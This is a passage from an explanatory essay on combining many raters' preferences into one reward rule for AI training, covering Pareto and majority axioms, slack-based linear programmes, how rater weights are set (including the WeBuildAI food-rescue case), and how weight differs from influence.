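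The arithmetic mean of the raters' own weights, (0.55, 0.26), agrees with every unanimous preference, so it ranks the plain answer with a warning above the plain answer without one. Unlike pooling, this method requires enough comparisons from each rater to estimate their weights separately.

The reversal also depends on how the raters choose. If they picked answers with the Bradley–Terry probabilities their weights imply, the majority would split almost evenly between the breezy and the plain answer, and the fitted weights would be about (0.53, 0.23), close to the arithmetic mean. Real raters are probably somewhere in between, like the participants in the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues.

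### A rule that respects unanimity and majorities

Ge and colleagues prove that taking majority labels first and then fitting a weighted sum to them satisfies pairwise majority consistency. But they also prove that no weighted rule based only on which option wins each majority contest can guarantee Pareto optimality.

The proof uses nine options with four features. Eight of the options have a value of 1 or −1 on one feature and 0 on the others, and the ninth has 0.2 on all four. The ninth option beats every other in a majority vote. But its score is a fifth of the sum of the four weights, which is always less than the largest weight (ignoring signs), and one of the other eight options scores exactly that largest weight. So every weighted rule puts some option above the ninth. Whichever option that is, the same majority results could have come from five raters who all rank it below the ninth,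 and a method that chooses the weights using only majority results can't rule this out.

Ge and colleagues therefore propose leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, a method that also uses the unanimous pairs. It allows only rankings that some set of feature weights can produce and that agree with every unanimous preference. Of the options that can come first in such a ranking, it puts the one with the highest Copeland score first. It then keeps that option in place, fills second place in the same way, and continues down the list. At each step, a computer checks whether suitable weights exist, and the number of checks grows at most with the square of the number of options.

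The method satisfies both demands. If most raters rank an option first, that option also wins, and a winning option never loses because a rater moves it up. A drawback is that merging two populations can change the outcome even if the method gives both the same ranking.

The guarantee assumes that each rater's full ranking comes from some set of weights over the listed features. If raters care about something that isn't on the list, there may be no weighted rule that agrees with all their unanimous preferences, in which case the method returns nothing. The method also requires the majority's choice on every pair of options and whether the raters were unanimous, which developers would have to estimate from samples. It determines a ranking of the options in the data, but many sets of weights usually produce that ranking, and they may rank new answers differently. This matters if people are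 supposed to read the weights as the collective standard.

*Differential Voting* (January 2026) keeps the fitting procedure but changes the loss to one designed to imitate a chosen voting rule. Developers could then select a rule openly instead of getting the Borda count by default. But the fitted rule is still restricted to weighted sums. If the loss imitates Copeland's rule by using only majority results, the impossibility result applies to it. Ge and colleagues show that the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with raters, also loses Pareto optimality when restricted to rankings that feature weights can produce.

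### More flexible scores and balanced comparisons

Allowing more complicated scores than weighted sums doesn't remove the problem, as Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. They consider polynomials, which can include terms such as detail squared or detail times caution. For any limit on the polynomial's degree, they construct a set of options on which the best fit reverses a unanimous preference. In their construction, two raters want only the first feature, x, and one wants only the second, y, but the best-fitting polynomial is close to −x − y, which penalises both.

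The failure requires more options for higher-degree polynomials, eight for degree 2 and 14 for degree 3. Hollender and Kraiczy prove a similar result for small neural networks with one hidden layer and suitably bounded parameters. They conjecture that it extends to networks of any fixed size, including the transformers behind language models. These are worst cases that rely on very carefully placed options.

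Changing the comparisons is more promising. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a fitted weighted sum satisfies Pareto optimality, even on pairs that nobody has compared, when the differences between compared options all have the same length and point in every direction equally often. The result also requires that at least two raters want different things. With such balanced data, a rater's total loss depends only on the length of the rule's vector and its angle to the rater's vector. A rule that reverses a unanimous preference cannot be the best fit, because turning its vector towards the direction that everyone likes would reduce its angle to every rater's vector and lower every rater's loss.

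Both conditions matter. Even if every direction is equally common, Pareto optimality can fail when differences are longer in some directions than in others. Developers can make the lengths equal by dividing each difference by its length before fitting. To balance the directions, they may have to reweight comparisons or collect new ones, which is harder when features tend to occur together.

Under the Bradley–Terry loss, a rule fitted to balanced comparisons points exactly towards the arithmetic mean of the raters' unit vectors. The loss from a choice differs from the loss from the opposite choice by exactly the difference in scores, so the total loss splits into one part that depends only on the length of the rule's vector and another that is lowest when the vector points towards that mean. In the 70/30 example, pooling balanced comparisons therefore gives the direction (0.55, 0.26) again.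 This rule keeps every unanimous preference, and the minority still wins only 21% of the disputed pairs.

### The smallest departure from a weighted sum

Some preferences are impossible to express as a weighted sum. If three options have values of 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature, no weight puts the middle one first. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, ask how far a rule must depart from a weighted sum to satisfy the two demands anyway. They give each option *a* a personal correction, or slack, so that its score becomes θ · *a* + ε_a. They then look for the weights and corrections that minimise the total slack

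|ε₁| + |ε₂| + … + |ε_m|

for *m* options, subject to

θ · (*a* − *b*) + ε_a − ε_b ≥ η

for every pair in which all raters, or a majority of them, prefer *a* to *b*. The margin η is a small positive number that prevents ties. Each feature weight must be between −1 and 1, since otherwise the computer could meet any margin by making the weights huge. This is a linear programme, a kind of problem that computers solve efficiently. If majority preferences run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the method drops enough majority pairs to break the circle but keeps all the unanimous ones.

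The programme always has a solution, whatever the raters' preferences. The total slack is at most about η × m²/4, and at least half of that in the worst cases. The upper bound comes from setting all the feature weights to zero and using only corrections to space the options η apart, so it does not depend on how informative the features are. The slack is also a doubtful measure of distance from a weighted sum. In the example with three options, a weight of 1 requires a correction of slightly more than 1 to put the middle option first, ahead of the option with value 2. If the weight is half the margin, a correction of one and a half margins is enough. A tiny total slack may therefore only mean that the margin is tiny. Even when suitable weights exist, the slack is zero only if they can achieve the chosen margin.

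New answers have no corrections, so developers can use only the feature weights for them. The weights with the least slack don't always get the most pairs right, so Nasipuri and colleagues add a penalty, scaled by a parameter λ, to the programme for each pair on which the weights alone fall short of the margin. Raising λ generally reduces violations and increases slack, but the slack never exceeds (η + Δ√d) × m²/4, where *d* is the number of features and Δ is the largest distance between the features of two options in a required pair.

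The researchers tested the method on data from the Habermas Machine, a system that writes statements that a group might agree on. In each of the 2,710 elections in the data, five people ranked four statements. For each trial, the researchers sampled 500 elections and used a language model to turn each of their 2,000 statements into a list of 768 numbers. They then counted how often the weights alone reversed a unanimous or majority preference.

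| Method | All required pairs reversed | Unanimous pairs reversed | Other majority pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley–Terry fit | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Least slack | 1.59% | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Least slack with penalty | 1.39% | 0.44% | 1.72% |

Nasipuri and colleagues report a 16.12% reduction in violations. This is a drop in percentage points, from 17.51% to 1.39%, so the new method removes about nine-tenths of the violations. But the comparison favours the new method, because the researchers counted violations on the same pairs that they had required the programme to satisfy, and 768 weights give it a lot of freedom to fit at most 3,000 pairs. The result doesn't show how well the weights would do on new statements, which is what matters for training a language model. The weights also aren't readable, since the 768 numbers have no names.

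### How often unanimity fails, and whether majorities should always win

In the Habermas Machine data, the pooled fit reversed about one unanimous preference in 45. Halpern and colleagues consider perfect unanimity unlikely in practice, and Hollender and Kraiczy agree that it becomes rarer as the number of raters grows. However, it is common in panels of five, where the percentages in the table imply that about a quarter of the required pairs were unanimous. Pareto optimality therefore matters most when few parties have a say, such as the partners in a firm. Hollender and Kraiczy have another case in mind, in which the "voters" are a handful of written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and an answer that is better on every principle should get a higher score.

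Small panels can also be unanimous by chance. If 80% of a population prefers one statement, a random panel of five will unanimously prefer it about a third of the time. Even when the population is evenly split, one panel in 16 will be unanimous. A method that treats every unanimous panel as a strict requirement will enforce some preferences that the wider population doesn't share. This is a reason to be careful about which pairs count as unanimous. The requirement itself still stands, because it is hard to see who would benefit from reversing a preference that everyone affected shares.

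Pairwise majority consistency is more controversial. With two uniform groups, the larger one is the majority on every disputed pair, so the rule has to reproduce its whole ranking. Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality does this in the example with the breezy answers, following the minority's preferences only where the majority shares them. A group with 51% would get the same result as one with 70%, and if two people in a population of 100 changed sides, the whole ranking could switch from one group's to the other's. Because of this, Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that majority consistency is even desirable, and suggest that a rule between the two groups may often be better. Their balanced data restore Pareto optimality but not majority consistency.

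Any rule that gives a minority its proportional share must violate majority consistency, so counting majority violations doesn't measure error. In the 70/30 example, the angular mean never reverses a preference that both groups share, but with evenly spread options it overrules the majority on 20% of all pairs. That is close to the 22.71% that Nasipuri and colleagues recorded for the pooled fit.

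## How much each rater should count

All the methods for merging views need rater weights, α. In the running example, the weights follow the 70/30 split of the raters. A developer could instead give more weight to the people a system affects most, to the best informed, or to whoever is in charge of the system.

The choice of weights matters most when the raters' views are far apart. Suppose the minority's weight rises from 0.3 to 0.5 and the options are evenly spread. If the two groups are 120 degrees apart, the arithmetic mean rule turns by 35 degrees and reverses its ranking of 19% of pairs of options, compared with 4 degrees and 2% if they are 20 degrees apart.

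### Equality

When raters simply want different things, nobody has a neutral measure of whose wishes deserve more weight, and equal weights don't require one. They are also harder to abuse, since anyone who sets unequal weights can choose them to get a particular result.

The effect of equal weights depends on what counts as one rater. When Baharav and colleagues counted each country in the Moral Machine data as one voter, a respondent from a country with 1,000 responses had a hundred times the weight of one from a country with 100,000. In pooled RLHF data, a rater who labels 500 pairs has five times the weight of one who labels 100, unless the developers divide each label's contribution by the number of labels that rater supplied. Weighting raters equally also gives no weight to people who were not asked.

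### Share of the population

If the raters don't proportionally represent the people who should count, developers can correct for it by weighting each group by its share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Suppose people over 60 hold the minority view and make up 30% of the population, but only 15 of the 100 raters. Each older rater then gets a weight of 30/15 = 2, and each younger one 70/85 = 0.82. Under the arithmetic mean, with the two groups 120 degrees apart, this raises the share of disputed pairs decided in the older group's favor from 8% to 21%. The weighting also makes the result less precise, because each older rater's errors count double. The sample becomes roughly as informative as 85 equally weighted raters.

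The correction works only if the older people who took part resemble those who didn't. Dai (2026), in *Who is the public?*, reports on a workshop where researchers discussed this problem. A typical academic study recruits people online for up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 US states, and the researchers were unsure how this pay affects who takes part. Weighting by age can't correct for a difference between people who accept such work and people of the same age who don't. (Some methods avoid demographic categories and infer groups and their sizes from the choices themselves.)

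Developers also have to decide which population to match. Dai describes polling in which AI experts and users of the chatbot Claude were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative. So a sample weighted to resemble a product's users could lead to a different rule from one weighted to resemble the country. Dai also discusses a third approach, hearing from anyone who wants to report something. That gives the most say to the most motivated people, who may have unusual views.

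No correction can help a group with no raters at all, because any multiple of zero is still zero.

### Stake in the outcome

It seems wrong to give two people the same say when a decision could take an hour of one person's time and leave the other without meals for a week. But stakes are hard to measure, and people have a reason to overstate their own. Stakes also change from case to case, so a fixed α won't always match them.

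412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, let the people involved settle such weights themselves. It collects surplus food from shops and other donors, picks a local organisation to receive it, and asks volunteers to deliver it. On a busy day, each dispatcher handled over 100 donations and often chose whichever recipient was convenient. As a result, 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm to recommend recipients, and someone had to decide how far volunteers should drive to reach people in greater need.

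For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year building the algorithm with donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff. All three staff members who oversaw the matching took part. The others answered an email from the charity, and the researchers paid them $10 an hour. All but one of the participants were white, and most of those who reported their education had a degree.

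The people who eat the food arguably have the most at stake, but they took no part and so had no direct weight. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients rarely know how the food reaches them, and that the charity had no contact details for them. Staff at the recipient organisations represented their interests instead.

#### How participants built their models

The researchers drew up a list of factors from earlier interviews, including travel time, local poverty and income, and the number of weeks since an organisation last received food. Each participant then thought aloud while answering 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation. The researchers used the Thurstone–Mosteller model to fit a weighted sum of the factors to each person's answers. They also tried neural networks and decision trees, but the weighted sum was the most accurate and the easiest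 to explain.

In another session, participants wrote their own rules by giving points to each factor. Thirteen people then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to update their learned models. Finally, the 15 who completed every session saw graphs of both their models, labelled only X and Y. A researcher went through every test case where the models' answers differed from each other or from the participant's. Ten people chose the learned model and five chose the rule they had written.

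Lee and colleagues found that, on 50 new comparisons, the learned models predicted people's answers with an average accuracy of 83%, against 78% for the written rules. One man still chose his own rule, which scored 76%, over a learned model that scored 90%, because he thought policy should follow from principles rather than from case-by-case answers. The method also affected what people seemed to want. One staff member's written rule favoured poverty and income, but she gave more weight to travel time in the comparisons because they reminded her of day-to-day operations. She decided the comparisons were closer to what mattered in practice.

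#### How they divided the votes

All but one participant thought a group's weight should depend on its role. The researchers averaged the splits participants proposed and divided each group's votes equally among its members.

| Group | Models | Share if all models counted equally | Share participants chose | Votes per model (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 3 | 13% | 46% | 15.3 |
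| Recipient organisations | 8 | 35% | 24% | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 26% | 19% | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 26% | 11% | 1.8 |

Participants gave the most weight to the staff, because the staff run the operation and know the whole system. Nearly everyone, including the donors, put donors last or joint last, because donors are no longer involved once the food leaves the building. The weights reflect knowledge and responsibility as well as stake, and the staff would probably not have come first if only stake had counted.

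The staff's large share matters because their models put much more weight on travel time and time since the last donation than on other factors, while the other three groups weighted everything except organisation size about equally. One volunteer was troubled that the staff gave so little weight to poverty, income and access to food. She still thought the algorithm was fair, because people had built it together, but she trusted the charity less.

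#### What changed in the allocation

The system is a virtual democracy in which votes have unequal weight. For each donation, the 23 models rank the eligible organisations, and a weighted Borda count combines the rankings. A dispatcher sees the top twelve and makes the final choice. The screen shows each organisation's Borda score, how each group ranked it on average, and the factors on which it stands out.

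Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations and compared its first choices with what the dispatchers had done.

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (Gini index, 0 = equal, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the lower half of recipients | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
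| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

In the simulation, food went to poorer areas without longer drives, so the trade-off the charity had worried about didn't appear. Part of the improvement probably came from having any systematic method, because the old pattern came partly from dispatchers remembering the organisations they had used recently. Choosing recipients at random gave an even lower Gini index of 32. The researchers didn't compare the algorithm with a version that weighted all 23 models equally, so we can't tell how much the unequal votes contributed.

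### Reliability

Some raters know more than others. If they all want the same thing and differ only in how often they correctly identify it, mathematics provides the best weights. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, consider people with "identical objectives" but different abilities, such as the heads of three departments in one firm. If a rater is right with probability *p*, the rater's vote should have the weight

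log(p / (1 − p)),

the logarithm of the odds that the rater is right. For an expert who is right 90% of the time, the weight is log 9 = 2.20. For two colleagues who are each right 60% of the time, it is log 1.5 = 0.41. Together the colleagues have 0.81, so the expert outvotes them.

Suppose an expert is right 90% of the time, two colleagues are each right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the expert says yes and both colleagues say no, the chance of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 when the true answer is yes and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 when it is no. Yes is therefore four times as likely, assuming neither answer was favoured beforehand. A weighted vote gives the same result because multiplying probabilities is equivalent to adding their logarithms. A simple majority of the three would be right 79% of the time, compared with 90% for the expert alone. In a weighted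 vote, six such colleagues who all disagreed with the expert would outvote them.

When all raters are equally reliable, the formula gives them equal weights. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* sets out when the best procedure is a simple majority, a weighted majority, or following a single expert, and when one answer should require more than a bare majority.

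#### Estimating reliability

The simplest way to estimate *p* is to give raters test questions with known answers. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) studies what happens when such estimates replace the true values. A rater who gets three out of three right has an estimated *p* of 1 and so an infinite weight, which would override everybody else. For short tests, Berend and Kontorovich analyse the weight p − ½, which is never more than one half. Another solution is to start from a prior belief about *p*. If every value is equally likely beforehand, three correct answers out of three give an estimated *p* of 0.8 and a weight of 1.39. Longer tests still leave some uncertainty. A rater with a true *p* of 0.9 will usually score between 84% and 96% on 100 questions, which corresponds to weights between 1.7 and 3.2.

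An organisation can also ask people to judge how competent the experts are, but poor judges will underrate good experts. In the model of *Towards Group Learning* (2022), a judge who is right with probability q perceives an expert's competence as

q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p),

which is how often the two would agree. A judge who is right 60% of the time would therefore put the 90% expert at only 58% and, using the log-odds formula, give them a weight of 0.32 instead of 2.20.

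If there are no known answers and no judges, the raters' agreement with each other can still help estimate how accurate each one is. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method for cases such as several doctors assessing the same patients. It starts with provisional answers, such as the majority vote, and estimates each rater's error rates against them. It then uses those error rates to improve the answers, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

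This can work because good raters agree with others more often. The 90% expert and either colleague agree on 58% of questions, while the two colleagues agree with each other on 52%. If errors are independent and equally common in both directions, doubling an agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives the product of the two raters' values of 2p − 1, where p is a rater's accuracy. The product is 0.16 for the expert and either colleague, and 0.04 for the two colleagues. If all three raters do better than chance, their accuracies must be 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6.

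#### When the premises fail

The reliability of a vote depends heavily on whether the raters' errors are independent. Berend and Kontorovich prove an upper limit on the chance that the vote is wrong, and it is below 1% for 228 independent raters who are each right 60% of the time. But if all 228 learned the same myth from the same website, they will all be wrong, and the vote will be no more reliable than one of them. The Dawid–Skene method would make this worse, because it would treat their agreement as evidence that they are right.

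The other premise fails when raters disagree about values, because there is no correct answer for them to find. If we apply the Dawid–Skene method to the 70/30 example, with raters who always follow their own weights, it treats the majority's preferences as the truth. The minority agrees with the majority on a third of pairs, so the method estimates that each minority rater is right 33% of the time. This gives each of them a log-odds weight of −0.69, so a minority rater's vote for the more cautious answer would count in favor of the other one.

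Reliability still matters for the factual part of a comparison. Developers could have specialists judge whether an answer is accurate, combine their verdicts using log-odds weights, and use the result as a feature. All the raters would still decide how much accuracy should count against, say, brevity.

Weighting people by their consistency instead would require no correct answers, but it could penalize careful raters. Lee and colleagues suggest investigating whether the accuracy of a person's learned model could indicate the quality of their participation. In their data, the volunteer who was troubled by the staff's priorities had put a lot of effort into her model, yet the learned version predicted only 68% of her answers. The rule she wrote herself predicted 88%, so the low figure may have been due to the learned model rather than carelessness.

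### Authority over the system

Organisations don't usually settle conflicting instructions by counting heads. A manager is responsible for the result and can overrule a subordinate, and an AI agent that works for both has to take this into account. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, model the agent as choosing the action *a* that maximises

w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + w_N U_N(a),

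where U measures how well the action serves each user and w is a priority weight that someone outside the system sets. *Harness-MU* (2026) has a similar objective, in which each user has an authority level in a strict hierarchy.

A hierarchy ranks people but doesn't give them weights. If a chief executive has a weight of 10 and each engineer a weight of 1, 11 engineers who care as much as the executive can outvote the executive. Raising the executive's weight to 100 doesn't guarantee that the agent will obey the executive, because two engineers with a lot at stake could still outweigh an executive with a slight preference. Yang and colleagues therefore add precedence as a hard constraint, so the agent may not satisfy a junior user's request at the expense of a conflicting request from a senior user.

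Yang and colleagues tested 26 language models on three tasks. In one, a chief executive orders a halt to the development of a new model, while an engineer asks to continue and to post updates on a personal blog. The agent has to list the instructions it accepts and then carry them out. Even leading models often failed to keep their priorities stable when users' goals conflicted. The tests measure whether models follow a hierarchy that someone has already specified. Yang and colleagues leave merging preferences with unequal weights to future work.

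Strict precedence is a poor fit for a weighted rule. If the executive's feature weights always come first, other people's weights matter only when two options tie exactly, which almost never happens with continuous features. The executive would then decide almost everything, including matters where they have no special standing. Authority usually covers particular subjects. In Yang and colleagues' access-control test, for example, a human resources director may see salary data and an engineer may not, regardless of rank. A weighted rule could similarly let the person in charge set the weights on certain features and let everyone else's views determine the rest.

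### Weights fitted to a reference

If developers already have scores they trust, they can choose the rater weights that best reproduce those scores. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, do this with AI models in place of raters. They give an example of why a mixture may be better than any of its members. In it, several medical models each favour their own sponsor's drugs, but these biases cancel in the average, leaving what a good doctor would want.

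In one experiment, researchers wrote 100 variations of an instruction to rate films and gave each to a language model. They then chose weights to bring the combined scores as close as possible to each film's average human rating, and tested those weights on films left out of the fitting. In another experiment, the model judged 1,000 moral scenarios. The reference for comparison was the same model's judgments under the original instruction, so the result doesn't show agreement with people.

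| | Error compared with the best single model, films | Error compared with the best single model, moral scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of zero or more | about 75% lower | about 52% lower |
| Weights of zero or more that add up to 1 | about 71% lower | about 52% lower |

A plain average did poorly, and for films it was worse than the best single model. Collina and colleagues also used nine language models' answers to predict how individual Americans responded to opinion polls. Combining the answers with fitted non-negative weights consistently beat the best single model there too.

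These weights measure how much each model helps imitate the reference, which is no reason to give a person more or less say. With 100 models, the best fit for films used only about 26 of them, and the best fit for moral scenarios about 18. The rest got a weight of zero because they were inaccurate or added nothing to the others. If the raters were people, most would have no say, and someone might be excluded just for agreeing with another rater. Fitting also doesn't settle who should choose the reference.

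### Who may set the weights

At 412 Food Rescue, the participants chose to give some votes more weight than others, and each had an equal say in the weights because Lee and colleagues took a plain average of their proposals. It seems reasonable to stop there rather than weight the proposals too, but the result still depends on who takes part, and only two of the 15 people who completed every session were donors. The researchers also decided who counted as a stakeholder and which factors to use, and they acknowledge that their own views may have influenced how they interpreted participants' comments.

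When training data pools several raters' labels, each rater's weight depends on which labels they supplied. Outsiders can work out the weights only if the dataset records who made each judgment, so they can't calculate them from datasets that keep only a consensus label.

People who ask a chatbot to choose for a group may hand over the decision without noticing. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, tested what three language models do when two users rate five options and want a joint recommendation. One case had these ratings:

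| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second user | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |

Option C has the highest total. Option D wins under the least misery rule, which picks the option with the highest minimum rating. D also has the highest weighted sum if the first user gets more than 62.5% of the weight. A model's recommendation of either option therefore implies a judgment about how much each user counts.

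Du collected 1,200 such conflicts, half with random ratings and half with real film ratings, and gave them to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. When users didn't mention how to combine their preferences, the models recommended a single option in 93% to 98% of cases. When users kept that decision for themselves, the models recommended a single option in only one of 3,600 responses. They nearly always explained what the different approaches would lead to and asked which one to use. When users told the models to decide, the models always did.

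The models applied both rules correctly in all 1,500 trials where Du told them which to use. When Du didn't specify a rule, their recommendations differed widely. The table shows the share of recommendations that went to the option with the highest total.

| Model | Random ratings, nothing specified | Random ratings, model told to decide | Film ratings, nothing specified | Film ratings, model told to decide |
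|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 52.8% | 26.9% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 81.0% | 60.9% | 86.0% |

Almost all the other recommendations matched least misery, but this doesn't show that the models had a settled policy. When Du repeated an identical request, the recommended option changed in 8% of cases for GPT, 10% for Qwen and 20% for Claude. The study covers only pairs of users with numerical ratings on a shared scale, and the models may treat larger groups talking in ordinary language differently. Even in this simple setting, though, two people who want a particular balance between their preferences have to ask for it.

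## Why a rater's weight is not the rater's influence

A rater's weight is a number used to calculate the collective rule. A rater's influence is how much the rule's decisions change when that rater's input changes. People who argue about weights usually care about influence, which can differ greatly from weight.

### Decisive votes

The difference between weight and influence is easiest to see in weighted voting, where each voter has a number of votes and a proposal passes if the votes in favour reach a quota. *Power in Weighted Voting Systems* (Brodie, 2011) uses a famous example in which three voters have 50, 49 and 1 votes and the quota is 51. The voter with 49 votes changes the result only if the voter with 50 is in favour and the voter with 1 is against. The voter with 1 vote changes it only if the voter with 50 is in favour and the voter with 49 is against. Each of them is decisive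 in one of the four ways the other two can vote, while the voter with 50 is decisive in three. The Banzhaf index divides each count by the total, which gives 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. If the quota were 52, the voter with 1 vote would never be decisive, and the other two would have 1/2 each.

A voter's Shapley–Shubik index is the fraction of possible orders in which that voter brings the total up to the quota, when voters join the yes side one at a time. Over all six possible orders, the three voters score 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

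The Banzhaf index assumes that each voter independently has a 50% chance of voting yes. The Shapley–Shubik index is equivalent to assuming that all voters have the same chance of voting yes, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, so voters tend to agree. Neither index takes account of what the voters want. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, discuss the objection that this makes such measures worthless. The objection has some force, but an index can still expose a badly designed rule. In 1965 the lawyer John Banzhaf used his index to criticise the county board of Nassau, New York. On his figures, the six members had 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes with a quota of 16, and the three members with the fewest votes could never change a result.

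Participants at 412 Food Rescue assigned 46 votes to staff, 24 to recipient organisations, 19 to volunteers and 11 to donors. If each group voted as a bloc on two possible recipients and a simple majority decided, both indices would give staff 1/2 and every other group 1/6. Donors would have as much influence as recipient organisations, despite having less than half as many votes. The charity's weighted Borda count doesn't behave like this, but the participants couldn't have known that from the percentages alone. The survey chapter *Voting Power* points to ways of measuring influence when voters have more options than yes and no.

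### Length, labels and variation

An averaged rule has no quota. On each pair of options, a rater contributes their rater weight times the difference between their scores for the two options, so a slight preference counts less than a strong one. Suppose three raters have rater weights of 50%, 49% and 1%, their feature weights are at right angles to each other, and the options are evenly spread. Removing the 49% rater reverses the rule on 25% of pairs, and removing the 1% rater reverses it on about 0.5%. Averaging therefore avoids the problem in Brodie's example, but a rater's influence can still differ from their rater weight in other ways.

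One is the length of a rater's weight vector. In the 70/30 example, suppose the developers forget to scale the vectors, and the minority's are three times as long, at (−1.5, 2.6). The average becomes

0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (−1.5, 2.6) = (0.25, 0.78),

which is 72 degrees from the majority's vector. The minority now wins 60% of the disputed pairs instead of 21%, although its rater weight is still 0.3.

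Fitted vectors differ in length, often for reasons that have little to do with how much raters care. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater who answers consistently gets a longer vector than one who wavers. A rater who has answered very few questions may get an extremely long one. If the developers add a penalty for length to prevent this, the same rater gets a short vector.

Developers who pool all the comparisons never calculate individual vectors, but the number of labels each rater supplies has the same effect. Suppose each of the 70 majority raters labels 20 pairs and each of the 30 minority raters labels 60. The minority then supplies 1,800 of the 3,200 labels, or 56%. If the comparisons are balanced, the pooled fit points towards the average of the raters' vectors, weighted by how many labels each rater supplied. This is the same direction as before, so the minority again wins 60%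 of disputes.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove a more general result, assuming that the training questions have the same mix as the questions the system will receive and that the system chooses between answers with Bradley–Terry probabilities. On average, pooled RLHF then benefits or harms each person exactly as if the system answered every question by drawing one of that question's labels at random and following it. In this lottery, a rater's chance of being drawn can vary by subject, so if cautious raters labelled most of the medical questions, they would usually decide the medical answers. The equivalence covers the total effect on each person, not the individual decisions. For example, a fitted rule with few features would spread some of that caution to other subjects.

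If the developers know who supplied each label, they can correct the imbalance. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that reweighting the raters' labels question by question can make a pooled fit reproduce any weighted average of the raters' feature weights. They also derive that giving one rater's labels slightly more weight moves the fitted rule in proportion to the gap between that rater's probability of choosing an option and the probability the model already predicts. Extra labels that match the prediction therefore have no effect.

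Length has less effect in a pool than in an average, because a pool records only choices. A rater whose scores for two options differ by 1 picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time, 23 points above chance. Tripling the length of the rater's vector raises that rate to 95%, about twice as far above chance, and further lengthening can add at most five points.

Influence also depends on how much each feature varies among the options the system encounters. Suppose detail and caution vary independently and follow normal distributions. The table shows how the minority fares under the arithmetic mean rule when only one thing in the example changes.

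| Change to the 70/30 example | Disputed pairs the minority wins |
|---|---|
| None | 21% |
| Minority's vectors are three times as long, or its raters each supply three times as many labels to a balanced pool | 60% |
| Caution varies a fifth as much as detail | 3% |
| Detail varies a fifth as much as caution | 69% |

In the last two rows, the raters' feature weights and rater weights are unchanged. A language model that has learned to be cautious in every answer would produce the third row. The minority raters would lose nearly every remaining dispute, but they might not mind, because they already have the caution they wanted.

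### Camps and the people between them

A small group can also have a large influence when the preferences of larger groups cancel out. Suppose 45% of raters want more detail, with weights (1, 0) on detail and caution, another 45% want less detail, with weights (−1, 0), and the remaining 10% care only about caution, with weights (0, 1). The average is (0, 0.1), so the rule ranks all options exactly as the 10% would. Even the voting indices, which would give each group 1/3, understate the small group's influence.

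A rater in a large camp is in the opposite position, because many others want the same thing. In the 70/30 example with 100 raters, each has a rater weight of 1%. Removing one majority rater reverses the averaged rule on about 0.2% of pairs, compared with about 0.5% for one minority rater. Removing a majority rater hardly turns the rule because that rater's vector points in roughly the same direction, whereas a minority rater's vector is almost at right angles to the rule.

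A minority rater has more than twice the individual influence of a majority rater, but the rule agrees with them much less often. The rule agrees with majority raters on 86% of pairs mainly because there are 70 of them. If any one of them left, the rule would still agree with that rater about as often. A developer who wants to know whether a group has a fair say should therefore look at both agreement rates and influence.

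### Adding up different people's scores

All these calculations add one person's scores to another's. Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, the best-known argument for doing so, concerns choices between risky prospects, such as a treatment with a 60% chance of success. It has three premises:

- **Individual rationality.** Each person's preferences follow the axioms of expected utility. This means that one can give every outcome a number, the person's utility, so that the person always prefers the prospect with the higher average utility.
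- **Collective rationality.** The collective preferences follow the same axioms.
- **Pareto indifference.** If every individual is indifferent between two prospects, so is the collective.

The conclusion is that collective utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant:

W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + w_nU_n + c.

Pareto indifference implies that prospects which give everyone the same utilities also have the same collective utility, so W can depend only on the list of individual utilities. If a fair coin decides between two prospects, each person's utility for the coin toss is halfway between their utilities for the two prospects, and by collective rationality W is also halfway between its values for the two prospects. The same holds for any other odds, and only a weighted sum plus a constant satisfies this condition for all prospects and odds.

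Collective rationality is the most disputed premise. Suppose two equally suitable patients need the only available kidney. Many people think a coin toss is fairer than giving it to one of them outright. But if the collective utility is the same whichever patient gets the kidney, the coin toss has the same utility too, so the collective can't prefer the toss. The premise about individuals is also hard to check here, since raters compare answers and never choose between gambles.

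Pareto indifference alone allows the weights to be zero or negative. If the collective must also prefer any prospect that is better for someone and worse for no one, the weights must be positive, but the two conditions don't determine their sizes.

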